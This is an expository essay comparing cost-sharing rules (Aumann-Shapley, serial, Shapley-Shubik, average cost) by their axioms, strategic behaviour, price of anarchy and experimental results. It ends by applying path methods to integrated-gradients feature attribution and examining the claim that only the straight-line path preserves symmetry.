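The Aumann-Shapley rule charges 0.5 per unit, so the households pay 0.5, 0.5 and 2. This breaks the upper bound for the two small households. The well could supply every household with one unit at no cost, so each small household's cap is C(3) = 0. Under the serial rule, each household gets one free unit and the large household alone pays for the rest, so the shares are 0, 0 and 3. The Shapley-Shubik shares are also 0.5, 0.5 and 2, because a small household pays 1 whenever it comes after the large one, which happens in half of the orders.

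The cap C(nqᵢ) is looser than the cap of C(nqᵢ)/n that the serial rule guarantees when marginal costs rise. No rule can guarantee the lower cap for every cost function. For example, if the cost is √Q and two agents want 1 and 4 units, the lower caps are 0.71 and 1.41, which add up to 2.12, less than the total cost of 2.24.

### Why each pair leads to its rule

If a rule is additive and satisfies the dummy axiom, demand monotonicity requires that a larger order from agent 1 leave unchanged the bundles at which her earlier units are added. Along a path, she pays the marginal cost of each bit of her good at the bundle where it is added. Suppose a larger order changed those bundles for her early units. Then we could choose a cost function under which her good costs something at the old bundles and nothing elsewhere, and her share would drop when she asked for more. (If necessary, we add a charge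 on the other goods so that the total cost never falls, which doesn't affect her share.) For an average of paths, the same holds for the probability of each bundle.

This lets us derive the serial path from the upper bound. Take two agents, and let agent 1 want exactly t units. By the upper bound, she must have all of them by the time total production reaches 2t, since otherwise she would pay something under a cost function that is zero up to 2t and positive afterwards. So agent 2 has at most t units when agent 1 reaches t. By demand monotonicity, this is still true if agent 1 wants more than t. The same reasoning with the agents exchanged shows that agent 1 has at most t units when agent 2 reaches t. The agents must therefore reach t together, for every t up to the smaller demand.

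With more than two agents, the same argument applies to each pair. If the cost depends only on the sum of two agents' demands, the other agents pay nothing and don't count towards the cap, so the two demands must grow at equal speed until one is fully met. Only the serial path satisfies this condition for every pair.

Friedman showed that the scale-invariant methods are those generated by scale-invariant paths, which look the same for all demands once we measure each agent's progress as a fraction of her demand. When agent 1 has received one unit, she is halfway if she wants 2 and a quarter of the way if she wants 4. Under demand monotonicity, agent 2 must have received the same amount in both cases, and the same argument works for any other pair of fractions. Agent 2's amount therefore stays constant while agent 1's grows. Every path must then run along the edges of the box, filling one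 agent's demand at a time, so the only remaining choice is the lottery over the order of the agents.

For the Aumann-Shapley rule, take the cube of total demand for two agents:

(q₁ + q₂)³ = q₁³ + 3q₁²q₂ + 3q₁q₂² + q₂³.

By additivity we can divide each term separately, and by the dummy axiom agent 1 pays all of q₁³ and none of q₂³. She pays some fraction a of q₁²q₂ and some fraction b of q₁q₂². Under scale invariance these fractions are the same for all demands, because a change of units turns q₁²q₂ into a multiple of itself. Her share is therefore

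q₁³ + 3a q₁²q₂ + 3b q₁q₂².

Average cost pricing requires it to equal

q₁(q₁ + q₂)² = q₁³ + 2q₁²q₂ + q₁q₂²,

so a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. In other words, each agent pays for a product in proportion to the power to which her demand appears in it. Higher powers of the total settle all other products in the same way. Sums of such products approximate any smooth cost function, so nothing remains to choose.

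In the earlier example, where Ann wanted 5 units and Bo wanted 1, this gives Bo a share of 1 + 10 + 25 = 36. The Shapley-Shubik rule sets both fractions to one half, which gives him 1 + 7.5 + 37.5 = 46.

### Why the other combinations fail

In the well example, average cost pricing conflicts with the upper bound, because it charges the small households 0.5 when the upper bound on their charge is zero.

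Scale invariance and the upper bound conflict because a scale-invariant path, measured in fractions of each agent's demand, can't depend on the sizes of the demands. If agent 2 wants a thousand times as much as agent 1, the upper bound requires agent 1's demand to be met before agent 2 has received more than a thousandth of hers. If the demands are reversed, agent 2's demand must be met first. But scale invariance requires the same path in both cases.

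The conflict between demand monotonicity and average cost pricing is less obvious, since average cost pricing is demand monotonic for a single good. It arises because a larger order must leave an agent's earlier units at the same bundles as before. Suppose the first unit produced costs 1 and all later units are free. Two agents who want one unit each pay 0.5 under average cost pricing. If agent 1 asks for 3 units instead, she must pay 0.75. But her first unit is still added at the same bundles, so it should still cost her 0.5. Her two extra units are added after the unit that costs 1 has been produced, so they should add nothing to her share.

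Any three of the four axioms include at least one of these conflicting pairs, so no rule satisfies three.

These conflicts arise because the rule has to handle every cost function. Sun and Sundararajan showed that the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik rules agree on a certain class of functions. Some of the conflicts disappear for that class, because the common rule is both demand monotonic and ordinal. The cost Q² belongs to the class, and the common rule for it is average cost pricing. But this rule still violates the upper bound. If two agents want 1 and 9 units, the first pays 10 at average cost, which exceeds her cap of C(2) = 4, while the serial rule charges her 2.

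Boyer and colleagues report a result by Sprumont that additivity, symmetry, a version of the dummy axiom and ordinality also single out the Shapley-Shubik rule. Here ordinality replaces both scale invariance and demand monotonicity.

Sundararajan and Najmi adapted two of Friedman and Moulin's three results to model explanation. In this setting, scale invariance means, for instance, that a temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. It leads to the Shapley-Shubik rule when combined with demand monotonicity, and to integrated gradients when combined with average cost pricing, which they call proportionality. They include symmetry among the axioms for both results, although the derivation from the cube above doesn't need it. They did not adapt the serial result, and their method of reducing explanations to cost-sharing problems assumes scale invariance.

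### Average cost against serial sharing for a single good

Five years before the theorem for different goods, Moulin and Shenker (1994), in *Average Cost Pricing Versus Serial Cost-Sharing*, compared the two rules when all agents want the same good. They characterized average cost pricing by additivity and monotonicity in the cost function, which means that if the cost of producing every quantity rises, nobody's share may fall. Boyer and colleagues state a version that replaces additivity with the requirement that when every unit costs the same, everyone pays that price per unit.

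The proof starts with two cost functions that give the same bill for the actual order, where one never exceeds the other. No share can be larger under the lower function, and the shares have the same sum, so each person's share must be the same under both. Now let L be the straight line that gives the same bill as C for the actual order. The smaller of C and L at each quantity is a third function that also gives this bill and never exceeds either, so all three lead to the same shares. Under L, everyone pays the average cost per unit, so they also do under C.

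The serial rule violates this kind of monotonicity. Suppose the well dries up and the households buy all six units at 0.5 each. The bill is still 3, but every smaller order now costs more. The serial shares change from 0, 0 and 3 to 0.5, 0.5 and 2, so the large household gains from losing the well. Boyer and colleagues regard cost monotonicity as an incentive for agents to reduce costs, but here the large household has a reason to oppose an improvement.

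Moulin and Shenker used additivity and a Free Lunch axiom to single out the serial rule. Under Free Lunch, if the facility could give every agent as much as agent i wants at no cost, then agent i pays nothing, and the others divide the bill as if her units had already been supplied. Boyer and colleagues list two supporting conditions: an agent who demands more never pays less, and shares are proportional to demand when every unit costs the same.

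To see how this produces equal splitting, let every unit cost 1 and the demands be 1, 2 and 3. The shares must be 1, 2 and 3. Divide the bill into one for the first three units and one for the last three. The second bill is zero as long as production doesn't exceed three units, which is enough to give everyone one unit, so agent 1 owes nothing for it. Her whole share of 1 is therefore for the first bill. The others have larger demands, so they must each pay at least 1 for that bill. Since it totals only 3, they pay exactly 1 each.

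We can split the first bill further, into three units that cost 1 each. Agent 1 never pays more than the others, so she owes at most a third of each unit. Her three shares have to add up to 1, so she pays exactly a third of each unit, and so do the others. By additivity, the agents split these units equally whatever each unit costs. We can then set agent 1 aside and repeat the argument for agents 2 and 3.

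### When agents pay and leave

Moulin and Shenker's other characterization of average cost pricing combines additivity with a version of consistency. Consistency means that if some agents pay their shares and leave, and the rest apply the same rule to what remains, nobody's share changes. Versions of consistency differ in how they define what remains.

One possibility is to hold the departing agents' payments fixed and keep serving their demands. With C(Q) = Q² and demands of 1, 2 and 3, the average-cost shares are 6, 12 and 18. If agent 3 pays 18 and leaves, the other two divide the remaining 18 in proportion to their demands and again pay 6 and 12. The serial shares are 3, 11 and 22. If agent 3 pays 22 and leaves, the others face a bill of (z + 3)² − 22 for z units, or zero if that is negative. The first two units now cost 3 and the third costs 11, so the serial rule charges agents 1 and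 2 1.5 and 12.5 instead of 3 and 11. But if agent 1 leaves first, the other serial shares stay the same. Boyer and colleagues use "weak consistency" for the weaker requirement that shares stay the same when the smallest demanders leave. They list the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik rules as inconsistent.

Friedman reached a different verdict with a different definition, under which all three rules are consistent. His sufficient condition is that a rule come from associative paths. Roughly, this means that if we stop at a bundle partway along the path and treat it as the whole order, the path to it is the same route cut short. On the diagonal, taking a fraction s of the bundle tq gives s(tq) = (st)q, which is the associative law for multiplication. On the serial path, the corresponding identity is

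min(s, min(t, qᵢ)) = min(min(s, t), qᵢ).

A path along the edges also passes. The self-dual serial rule fails because it switches from equal gains to equal losses halfway through each demand, and that halfway point moves when the demand shrinks. Friedman's *Weak and strong consistency in additive cost sharing* extends the result to random-order rules in general and to weighted versions of the three rules.

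Consistency matters for the choice of path because it can reduce a problem with many agents to problems with two. Friedman proved that the Aumann-Shapley and serial rules are each the only additive, consistent extension of their two-agent versions. This also holds under dummy consistency, a weaker axiom that covers only the departure of agents who never affect the cost. Friedman also showed that any additive rule that satisfies dummy consistency and demand monotonicity is consistent.

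Dummy consistency explains the uniqueness result. If only two agents affect the cost, removing the others doesn't change those two agents' shares, so each pair must follow the same path it would follow alone. Together, these two-agent paths determine the path for all the agents. Equal speeds for two agents and dummy consistency therefore imply the serial rule for any number of agents.

The Shapley-Shubik rule is different because it averages several paths. With two agents, each comes first with probability 1/2. With three, an even lottery between the orders 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 also gives each member of every pair a 1/2 chance of coming before the other, but agent 2 is always in the middle. If the cost is q₁q₂q₃ and everyone wants one unit, agent 2 pays nothing under this lottery and a third of the cost under Shapley-Shubik. Friedman found that the Shapley-Shubik rule is the only consistent extension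 that is scale invariant and treats agents the same regardless of their names.

Moulin left open how consistency in cost sharing relates to consistency in rationing. *Consistent cost sharing* (2012) answers this with a new definition of consistency, under which every additive and consistent rule corresponds to a monotonic and consistent rationing method. *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices* uses another reduced cost function to characterize Aumann-Shapley prices.

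### Two stages of production

*Responsibility and cross-subsidization in cost sharing* (Moulin and Sprumont, 2006) takes another approach for goods whose quantities are comparable, using an axiom called Distributivity. The axiom applies to production in two stages, such as using electricity to pump water and then paying for the electricity. If we first divide the electricity among the users, then treat their shares as demands for electricity and divide the bill, each user should pay the same as if we had divided the bill directly.

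For example, let Q units of water take P = Q² units of electricity, which cost P². With water demands of 1, 2 and 3, the serial rule assigns 3, 11 and 22 units of electricity. Applying the rule again, with these amounts as the demands for electricity, gives payments of 27, 299 and 970. Applying it once to the water demands, with the overall cost Q⁴, gives the same payments. Average cost pricing also passes this test, since it divides both the electricity and its cost in the proportions 1 : 2 : 3.

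Adding the dummy axiom and Ranking leaves essentially only the serial rule. Ranking says that when the cost function treats all goods symmetrically, an agent who asks for more never pays less than one who asks for less. The Aumann-Shapley rule can violate it. In the earlier counterexample, the cost function C = q₁q₂/(q₁ + q₂) is symmetric, but agent 1 paid 0.19 for 3 units while agent 2 paid 0.56 for 1 unit.

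### The rules side by side

The table covers different goods, except where an axiom applies only to homogeneous ones. Consistency is in Friedman's sense.

| Axiom | Aumann-Shapley | Serial | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinality | No | No | Yes |
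| Self-duality | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average cost pricing for homogeneous goods | Yes | No | No |
| Demand monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking for symmetric costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Group demand monotonicity | No | Yes | No |
| Upper bound for homogeneous goods | No | Yes | No |
| Independence of larger demands | No | Yes | No |

Counting the entries doesn't settle anything, because some axioms imply others and some matter far more in one application than in another.

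### Which axiom should give way?

Moulin holds that fairness and incentives should take priority over an invariance axiom when they conflict with it. On this view, demand monotonicity (an incentive axiom) and the upper bound (a fairness axiom) take precedence over scale invariance. When the agents all order metres of pipe, scale invariance is even somewhat harmful, because it requires the rule to ignore that one order is longer than another.

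This argument is convincing when custom or physics supplies the unit. It is weaker when the agents have to negotiate one, because each then has an incentive to argue for the unit that lowers her share. In that case, giving up scale invariance moves the incentive problem from the agents' orders to the negotiation over units.

The simple justification for average cost pricing is that identical units should have one price. Agents also gain nothing under it by splitting their orders among several accounts, but they can gain under the serial rule. With C(Q) = Q² and demands of 1 and 3, the serial rule charges 2 and 14. If the second agent instead places three separate orders of one unit, each of the four accounts pays 4. The second agent saves 2, and the first agent pays 2 more.

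The upper bound depends on a different idea of equality. At the well, the serial rule gives each household one of the three free units, so the large household pays 3, although it would pay only 1 if it had the well to itself. Average cost pricing spreads the free water over all six units, so the large household gets two thirds of the benefit. The rules differ in whether they divide cheap capacity equally among users or in proportion to their orders. Equal division among users seems reasonable for a natural resource they own in common, but it is harder to defend when one user's large order is the reason the facility exists.

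The cap also gives small users little protection when marginal costs fall. In the earlier example, agent 1 paid nearly twice as much under the serial rule as at average cost, but her cap was 30, three times her serial share.

Demand monotonicity is hard to object to in itself, but it can require giving up other properties. With economies of scale, the Aumann-Shapley rule satisfies it along with scale invariance and average cost pricing. When more of one good can make another more expensive, one has to choose among the three. The Shapley-Shubik rule keeps monotonicity and scale invariance by ignoring every bundle in which somebody has only part of her order. As Boyer and colleagues point out, it also requires the cost of serving each of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups of agents. For eight agents that is 255 costs, whereas the serial rule for a single good requires only eight.

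Boyer and colleagues think average cost pricing has good properties to support it when there is a single good. But they recommend the serial rule when the effect of large demands on small users is an important concern.

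## How do people behave under each rule?

Agents usually know the rule before they order, so it affects how much they ask for. This is true even of a demand monotonic rule, because an agent compares what each unit is worth to her with how much it adds to her cost share. Shenker faced this problem with the selfish users of the network switch.

Economists study behavior under a cost-sharing rule as a demand game. Each agent picks a demand, knowing how the rule will split the cost, and her payoff is the value of what she receives minus her share of the cost. A Nash equilibrium is a list of demands at which no agent could do better by changing only her own. A demand is dominated if some other demand gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the other agents do. A game is dominance solvable if repeatedly eliminating dominated demands leaves a single outcome.

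### Two identical agents

Suppose two agents each get a value of *a* from each unit they receive, and producing Q units in total costs C(Q) = Q²/2. The surplus, total value minus total cost, is *a*Q − Q²/2. It is largest at Q = *a*, where it equals *a*²/2.

Under the serial rule, an agent who orders no more than the other pays C(2q)/2 = q², so her marginal cost is 2q. Once her order exceeds the other's, she pays the full marginal cost, Q. If both order a/2, 2q and Q both equal a, so neither wants to change her order.

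Under average cost pricing, which is what the Aumann-Shapley rule becomes for a single good, agent i pays qᵢQ/2, and a small increase in her demand costs her (Q + qᵢ)/2 per unit. When each agent demands a/2, that increase costs her 3a/4 per unit but raises the total cost by a per unit. The other agent pays the remaining a/4 through the higher price. Both therefore order more, until each demands 2a/3.

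| | Demand of each agent | Total value | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial rule | a/2 | a² | a²/2 | a²/2 |
| Average cost | 2a/3 | 4a²/3 | 8a²/9 | 4a²/9 |

The agents lose a ninth of the possible surplus under average cost. The Shapley-Shubik rule leads to the same loss, because its shares equal the average-cost shares when the cost is quadratic.

The equilibrium is also easier to find under the serial rule. An extra unit never costs an agent more than 2q, so any order below a/2 is too small whatever the other agent does. Once each agent knows that the other will order at least a/2, any order above a/2 is too large, so the elimination ends after two rounds.

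Under average cost, if the other agent orders y, an agent's best order is a − y/2. It never makes sense to order more than a, so each agent should order at least a/2, and therefore at most 3a/4, and so on. Each step halves the range of sensible orders, which narrows toward 2a/3 but never shrinks to that single point. With three identical agents, this reasoning doesn't narrow the range at all. An agent's best order is a if the other two order nothing and 0 if they each order a, so we can't rule out any demand between 0 and a.

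### The results for rising marginal cost

Moulin and Shenker proved in 1992 that the serial rule behaves this well in general for a single good with rising marginal cost. They assume that agents prefer more of the good and smaller payments, and that their preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two equally good combinations of quantity and payment is at least as good as either. The demand game is then dominance solvable, and no group of agents can gain by deviating together from its unique equilibrium.

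The idea of the proof is easiest to see when agents value the good in money, with marginal values that don't rise. For any agent i, let mᵢ be the amount she would choose if everyone had to order the same amount as she did. Her marginal value at mᵢ equals C′(nmᵢ). Under the serial rule, nobody else has more than t when she reaches a quantity t, so the unit that takes her there costs her at most C′(nt), and orders below mᵢ are therefore dominated.

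Let agent 1 have the smallest mᵢ. All the others order at least m₁, so any unit beyond m₁ would cost her more than C′(nm₁), which is more than it is worth to her. She therefore orders exactly m₁. We can then treat her order as fixed and repeat the argument for the other n − 1 agents.

A similar argument covers coalitions. Suppose several agents change their demands together. For each, take the smaller of her old and new demands, and let agent i be the one with the lowest result. Up to that quantity, the serial path is unchanged. If agent i reduced her demand, she could have done so alone at the same price and would have gained nothing. If she raised it, each additional unit costs her more than her last one did, and that one was only just worth its price. She loses either way, so every coalition contains someone who would rather not take part.

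This protection assumes that agents can't hand goods to each other afterwards. De Frutos notes that they could otherwise gain by averaging their demands. In the earlier example with C(Q) = Q² and demands of 1, 2 and 3, suppose agents 1 and 3 both report 2. Each agent then pays 12, so agents 1 and 3 together pay 24 instead of 3 + 22 = 25. Agent 1 can then pass her spare unit to agent 3. A rule of this kind therefore needs a good that the operator can track, such as traffic through a switch.

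Moulin and Shenker also proved that no other smooth rule gives a unique equilibrium for all such preferences. This result applies to rules under which an agent's share doesn't depend on her name and rises with her demand, as Chen (2003) explains in *An experimental study of serial and average cost pricing mechanisms*.

The condition on names is essential. In the two-agent example, if agent 1 always goes first and pays only C(q₁), she orders a, and agent 2 orders nothing because any further unit costs more than a. The outcome is unique and efficient, but agent 1 receives the entire surplus.

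Under average cost, multiple equilibria require somewhat odd preferences. Suppose Q units cost Q² and both agents have the same tastes. An agent with 1 unit and a bill of 3 would pay 4 per unit for slightly more, but with 2 units and a bill of 6, she would pay 5. If the demands are 1 and 2, the average-cost shares are 3 and 6, and slightly more would cost the agents exactly 4 and 5 per unit. Neither wants to change, and the same is true if they swap demands, so there are at least two equilibria.

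These agents become more willing to pay after they have bought and paid more. De Frutos cites a result by Watts that average cost has at most one equilibrium when no agent behaves this way. So uniqueness for all preferences is a weaker argument for the serial rule than it sounds. Dominance solvability is a stronger argument, since average cost fails it even with three identical agents who have the simplest possible preferences.

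### Different goods

Friedman, in *Strategic Properties of Heterogeneous Serial Cost Sharing*, shows that the serial rule for different goods has the same strategic properties: a unique equilibrium, dominance solvability and robustness to coalitions. Many other rules have these properties too. The elimination argument relies on each agent's early units being unaffected by how far others go beyond her, not on the goods growing at equal speeds. These properties alone therefore give no particular reason to choose equal speeds.

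For example, agents 1 and 2 choose the width and height of a window that costs q₁q₂, and an extra metre is worth 5 − 4q₁ to agent 1 and 13 − 4q₂ to agent 2. On the serial path, the marginal cost of width at width t is at most t, so agent 1 orders at least 1 metre. By the same reasoning, agent 2 orders at least 2.6 metres. Agent 1 then knows that the height won't stop growing before her width does, so she orders exactly 1 metre. Beyond that point, height costs agent 2 1 per metre, so she orders 3 metres.

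The surplus under serial cost sharing is 21. Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, the agents would order about 0.86 and 3.14 metres, for a surplus of about 21.2. The best possible surplus is about 21.5. In this example, the serial equilibrium is easier to find but slightly worse for the agents as a group.

### Falling marginal cost

When marginal costs fall, larger orders cost less per unit, and an agent may be equally happy with a small order and a much larger one. A tiny change in someone else's demand can then make her switch from one to the other, and the game may have no equilibrium. De Frutos proved that when marginal costs fall, a smooth rule that always charges more for a larger demand can guarantee an equilibrium for all convex preferences only by making one agent a dictator.

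Moulin's *Cost Sharing under Increasing Returns* (1995) compares average cost, Shapley-Shubik and the serial rule. Of the three, only Shapley-Shubik and the serial rule always have at least one equilibrium on a narrower but reasonable class of preferences. According to de Frutos, these are preferences for which an agent's willingness to pay for another unit doesn't rise with the quantity she has or the amount she has paid.

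Moulin's paper also applies two fairness tests to the equilibria, and only the serial equilibria pass both. No Envy requires that nobody prefer another agent's quantity and bill to her own. When there are economies of scale, Stand Alone requires that nobody be worse off than if she had the technology to herself.

The decreasing serial rule, which starts from the largest demand, has an equilibrium for a different class of agents, those whose willingness to pay never falls as they pay more. Both classes include agents with concave values measured in money. Under the decreasing rule, each agent wants more when the others want more, so there can be several equilibria. De Frutos shows that the one with the smallest demands is best for everybody and is the only one that no coalition can improve on.

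If all agents have the same preferences, any equilibrium of either serial rule is efficient. Under the average cost rule, they order too little when marginal cost falls as output grows. For an extra unit, each of n identical agents pays (n − 1)/n of the average cost plus 1/n of the marginal cost, which is more than the marginal cost because the average is higher.

### How much surplus can the agents lose?

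The serial rule is efficient for identical agents, but not for agents who value the good differently. In the example with C(Q) = Q²/2, suppose agent 1 gains a/2 per unit while agent 2 still gains a. The efficient plan gives all a units to agent 2. Under the serial rule, agent 1 orders a/4 and agent 2 orders 3a/4. The total is efficient, but a quarter of the units go to agent 1, who values them half as much as agent 2 does. This reduces the surplus by a²/8, a quarter of its maximum.

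Average cost does better here. Agent 2 orders a, agent 1 finds the price too high and orders nothing, and the outcome is fully efficient. So neither rule is better for all preferences.

One can still compare their worst cases. The price of anarchy is the smallest possible ratio of equilibrium surplus to efficient surplus. Moulin's *The price of anarchy of serial, average and incremental cost sharing* (2008) calculates it for quadratic and piecewise linear costs, over all convex preferences in which agents measure value in money. For the cost Q² and n agents, the ratios are

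1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/(2n − 1)) for the serial rule, and

4/(n + 3) for average cost.

Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden later derived both from a single formula that also covers mixtures of the two rules. A switch can implement such a mixture by sending each packet at random to a serial queue or an ordinary one.

| Agents | Serial rule | Average cost | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
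| 3 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Average cost has the better guarantee for two or three agents, and the serial rule does for four or more. With two agents, the serial rule does worst in the example with values of a/2 and a, while average cost does worst when agent 1 gains 0.8a per unit. In that case the agents order 1.2a in total, which is too much, and a third of it goes to agent 1, who values it less.

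In large groups, most of the lost surplus comes from overordering. A group of n identical agents keeps all of the possible surplus under the serial rule but only 4n/(n + 1)² of it under average cost, which is less than 10 per cent for 40 agents. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden show that if values are linear and marginal cost rises strictly, total production under the serial rule is efficient, so any loss comes from how the units are divided.

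Incremental cost sharing, the third rule in Moulin's paper, charges each agent C(Q) − C(Q − qᵢ), the cost that she adds to everyone else's order. Each agent then faces the full marginal cost, but the payments exceed the bill when marginal costs rise. The two identical agents would each pay 3a²/8 for a/2 units, a total of 3a²/4 for a bill of a²/2. In later work, Moulin showed that rules with negative shares, which pay some agents to take part, can cover the bill exactly and still lead to an efficient equilibrium for any quadratic cost.

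### What people do

Chen describes a study by Kolpin and Aadland of irrigation ditches in Montana, where ranchers use both kinds of rule to share the cost of maintaining the main ditch. On some ditches, everyone pays the same rate, for example per irrigated acre. On others, the ranchers divide the ditch into segments, and those whose water passes through a segment pay for it.

The worst-case ratios assume that people find the equilibrium, and laboratory experiments have tested whether they do. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Serial Cost Sharing Rule* (Razzolini, Reksulak and Dorsey, 2004) found that subjects needed some time to learn but then reached almost efficient allocations. *Congestion allocation for distributed networks* (Chen, Razzolini and Turocy, 2007) reports that each subject in that experiment played with three computerized players and knew her own payoffs but not theirs.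 That task is easier than playing with three people who are also still learning.

Chen compared the serial rule with average cost in two-player games, using 484 subjects in 36 sessions. Producing Q units in total cost Q². Each unit was worth 16.1 to the first player and 20.1 to the second, and each player could order from 1 to 12 units. In equilibrium, the first player orders 4 units under either rule, and the second orders 6 under the serial rule and 8 under average cost.

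In one treatment, the players saw the full table of payoffs and played eight rounds, each with a new partner. By the last round, 89 per cent played the equilibrium under the serial rule and 81 per cent under average cost, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In four other treatments, players knew only their own choice and payoff after each round, much like users of a network. They played 150 rounds, with either the same partner or random ones. With random partners and simultaneous moves, the share of equilibrium play ranged from 47 to 67 per cent across sessions under the serial rule, and from 15 to 17 per cent under average cost. The serial rule also did better when one player could change her order only every fifth round.

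Chen, Razzolini and Turocy ran a harder test with 240 subjects in groups of four. Each unit was worth 48, 54, 58 or 60, depending on the player's type, and the cost was again Q². Under the serial rule, the equilibrium demands are 6, 7, 8 and 9 units, for a total of 30. Average cost had 19 equilibria because players could order only whole units. All 19 had a total of 44 units, and no demand was dominated. Subjects played 50 rounds with random regrouping.

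The table shows the percentage of the maximum surplus that players reached, as a range across sessions. For Chen's games with limited information, it covers the sessions with random partners and simultaneous moves.

| Players | Information | Serial rule | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full | 81–87 | 78–83 |
| 2 | Own payoff only | 79–82 | 61–66 |
| 4 | Full | 84–87 | 58–66 |
| 4 | Own payoff only | 73–77 | 49–63 |

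In the four-player game, groups that knew almost nothing did better under the serial rule than fully informed groups did under average cost.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of values and costs, not from learning. Chen and colleagues give benchmarks of about 96 per cent for both rules' equilibria, but these include fixed payments they added to make equilibrium earnings equal. Without these payments, the serial equilibrium yields 770 of a possible 881, or 87 per cent, while the average-cost equilibrium of 4, 10, 14 and 16 units yields 568, or 64 per cent. Fully informed groups came close to both figures. Different values could have favored average cost, as the example with two unequal agents showed.

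The learning results are harder to attribute to the chosen values. Under the serial rule, a player's share doesn't depend on larger demands, so the smallest demander can find her best order by trial and error while the others are still experimenting. Once she settles on it, the next player has an easier problem. With limited information, the two types with the smallest equilibrium demands did approach equilibrium faster than the other two. Under average cost, every change by one player alters everyone's payoff, and Chen and colleagues found no such pattern.

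They also simulated nine other environments with a learning model fitted to the data. The serial rule kept its advantage when further units were worth as much as earlier ones or less, but the two rules performed about equally when further units were worth more.

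## Does symmetry force the straight line?

Results about incentives don't tell us which path to use for explaining a prediction, because a pixel can't change its value in response to its share. Sundararajan and colleagues gave two other reasons for choosing the straight line. It is the simplest path to define, and they claimed as a theorem that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

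Two features are symmetric for a model if swapping their values never changes the output. For example, all the features are symmetric in a model that applies a sigmoid function to x₁ + x₂ + x₃. A method preserves symmetry if it gives equal shares to any two symmetric features with the same baseline value and the same input value. This requirement is hard to object to, since two such features play the same role in both the model and the comparison. But it doesn't restrict how a method divides shares between features that change by different amounts, which is exactly when the serial path and the diagonal differ.

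### The serial path preserves symmetry

When applied to a model, the serial rule moves every feature from its baseline value towards its input value at speed 1 and stops each one when it arrives. If F is symmetric in features i and j, and they have the same baseline value and the same input value, then they are equal at every point on the path, so the partial derivatives ∂ᵢF and ∂ⱼF are equal there. The two features also move at the same speed, so their shares are equal.

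When the features of F = x₁x₂x₃ go from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 3, and the diagonal path gives each feature a share of 1. On the serial path, all three features reach 1 together and get 1/3 each. Feature 3 then rises alone to 3 and gets another 2, so the shares are 1/3, 1/3 and 7/3. Both methods give features 1 and 2 equal shares, as symmetry requires, but they divide the output differently.

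The theorem is therefore false as stated. Its proof starts with a path that isn't straight and two features whose values differ at some point along it, then constructs a symmetric model in which they get unequal shares. But the proof covers only the case where every feature goes from 0 to 1. A path method has a separate path for each pair of baseline and input, and the serial path for this pair is the straight line. The proof doesn't cover an input such as (1, 1, 3).

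Later papers differ in how much of the claim they accept. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) describes the straight line only as the simplest path that preserves symmetry, and adds that many other path methods satisfy different combinations of the axioms. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) repeats the claim in full. Its example is a function that returns the smaller of two features, both of which go from 0 to 1, and it says that only the straight line gives each feature a share of 1. The shares can't both be 1, because the output rises by only 1, and the straight line runs along a kink where the shares are undefined. The example also can't distinguish the straight line from the serial path, because the two are the same between these points.

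### The other axioms in the 2017 paper

The other five axioms are completeness, linearity (additivity for weighted sums), the dummy axiom, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Every path method satisfies the first three for smooth models.

Sensitivity requires that if the baseline and the input differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero share. The plain gradient fails this test. If the output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues note that completeness alone doesn't guarantee sensitivity, because a path could move other features away from their starting values and back, and give them part of the credit. The serial path moves only features whose baseline and input values differ, so when there is just one, completeness gives it the whole change in output.

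Implementation invariance requires networks that compute the same function to get the same shares. Sundararajan and colleagues used it to reject two methods that pass credit back through a network layer by layer. In their example, two differently built networks both compute max(x₁ − x₂ − 1, 0) for non-negative inputs, and the features go from (0, 0) to (3, 1). Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The serial path gives 1 and 0 for both, because feature 2 has stopped changing by the time feature 1 passes 2 and the output starts to rise. These axioms all allow feature 2 a share of 0, though it looks odd because setting feature 2 back to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 2.

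The 2017 paper assumed only that the model is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which doesn't guarantee completeness. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give the counterexample of Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. They prove completeness for models whose output can't change faster than some fixed rate and that are differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

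The serial path can fail this condition even when the diagonal satisfies it. Suppose the output is the larger of two features that go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The diagonal leaves the kink at x₁ = x₂ immediately, but the serial path runs along it until both features reach 1. The serial shares are therefore undefined unless we add a convention, such as Haimanko's averaging of derivatives.

Lerma and Lucas also assume a smooth path, and the serial path has corners. This is only a technicality, because movement along the path can slow to a stop at each corner and then gradually resume. This makes the path a smooth function of time without changing the shares.

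### An artificial counterexample and an older one

Lerma and Lucas worked out that, on a smooth monotone path where every feature keeps moving, two features with the same baseline and the same input get equal shares for all symmetric models only if they move together throughout.

The picture of the window shows why. For F = x₁x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1, the shares are the areas below and above the path. These areas differ if the path strays to only one side of the diagonal, but they may be equal if it strays to both. The proof therefore uses a model that responds only over a stretch where the path stays on one side. The model in the 2017 proof was meant to do this too, but its definition gives two different values when one feature is below the stretch and the other is above it.

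When the features have different baselines or inputs, nothing in this argument makes the path straight. Lerma and Lucas give an example for two features that go from p to q. If both increase, feature i follows

γᵢ(t) = pᵢ + t(qᵢ − pᵢ) + t(t − 1)((p₁ − p₂)² + (q₁ − q₂)²).

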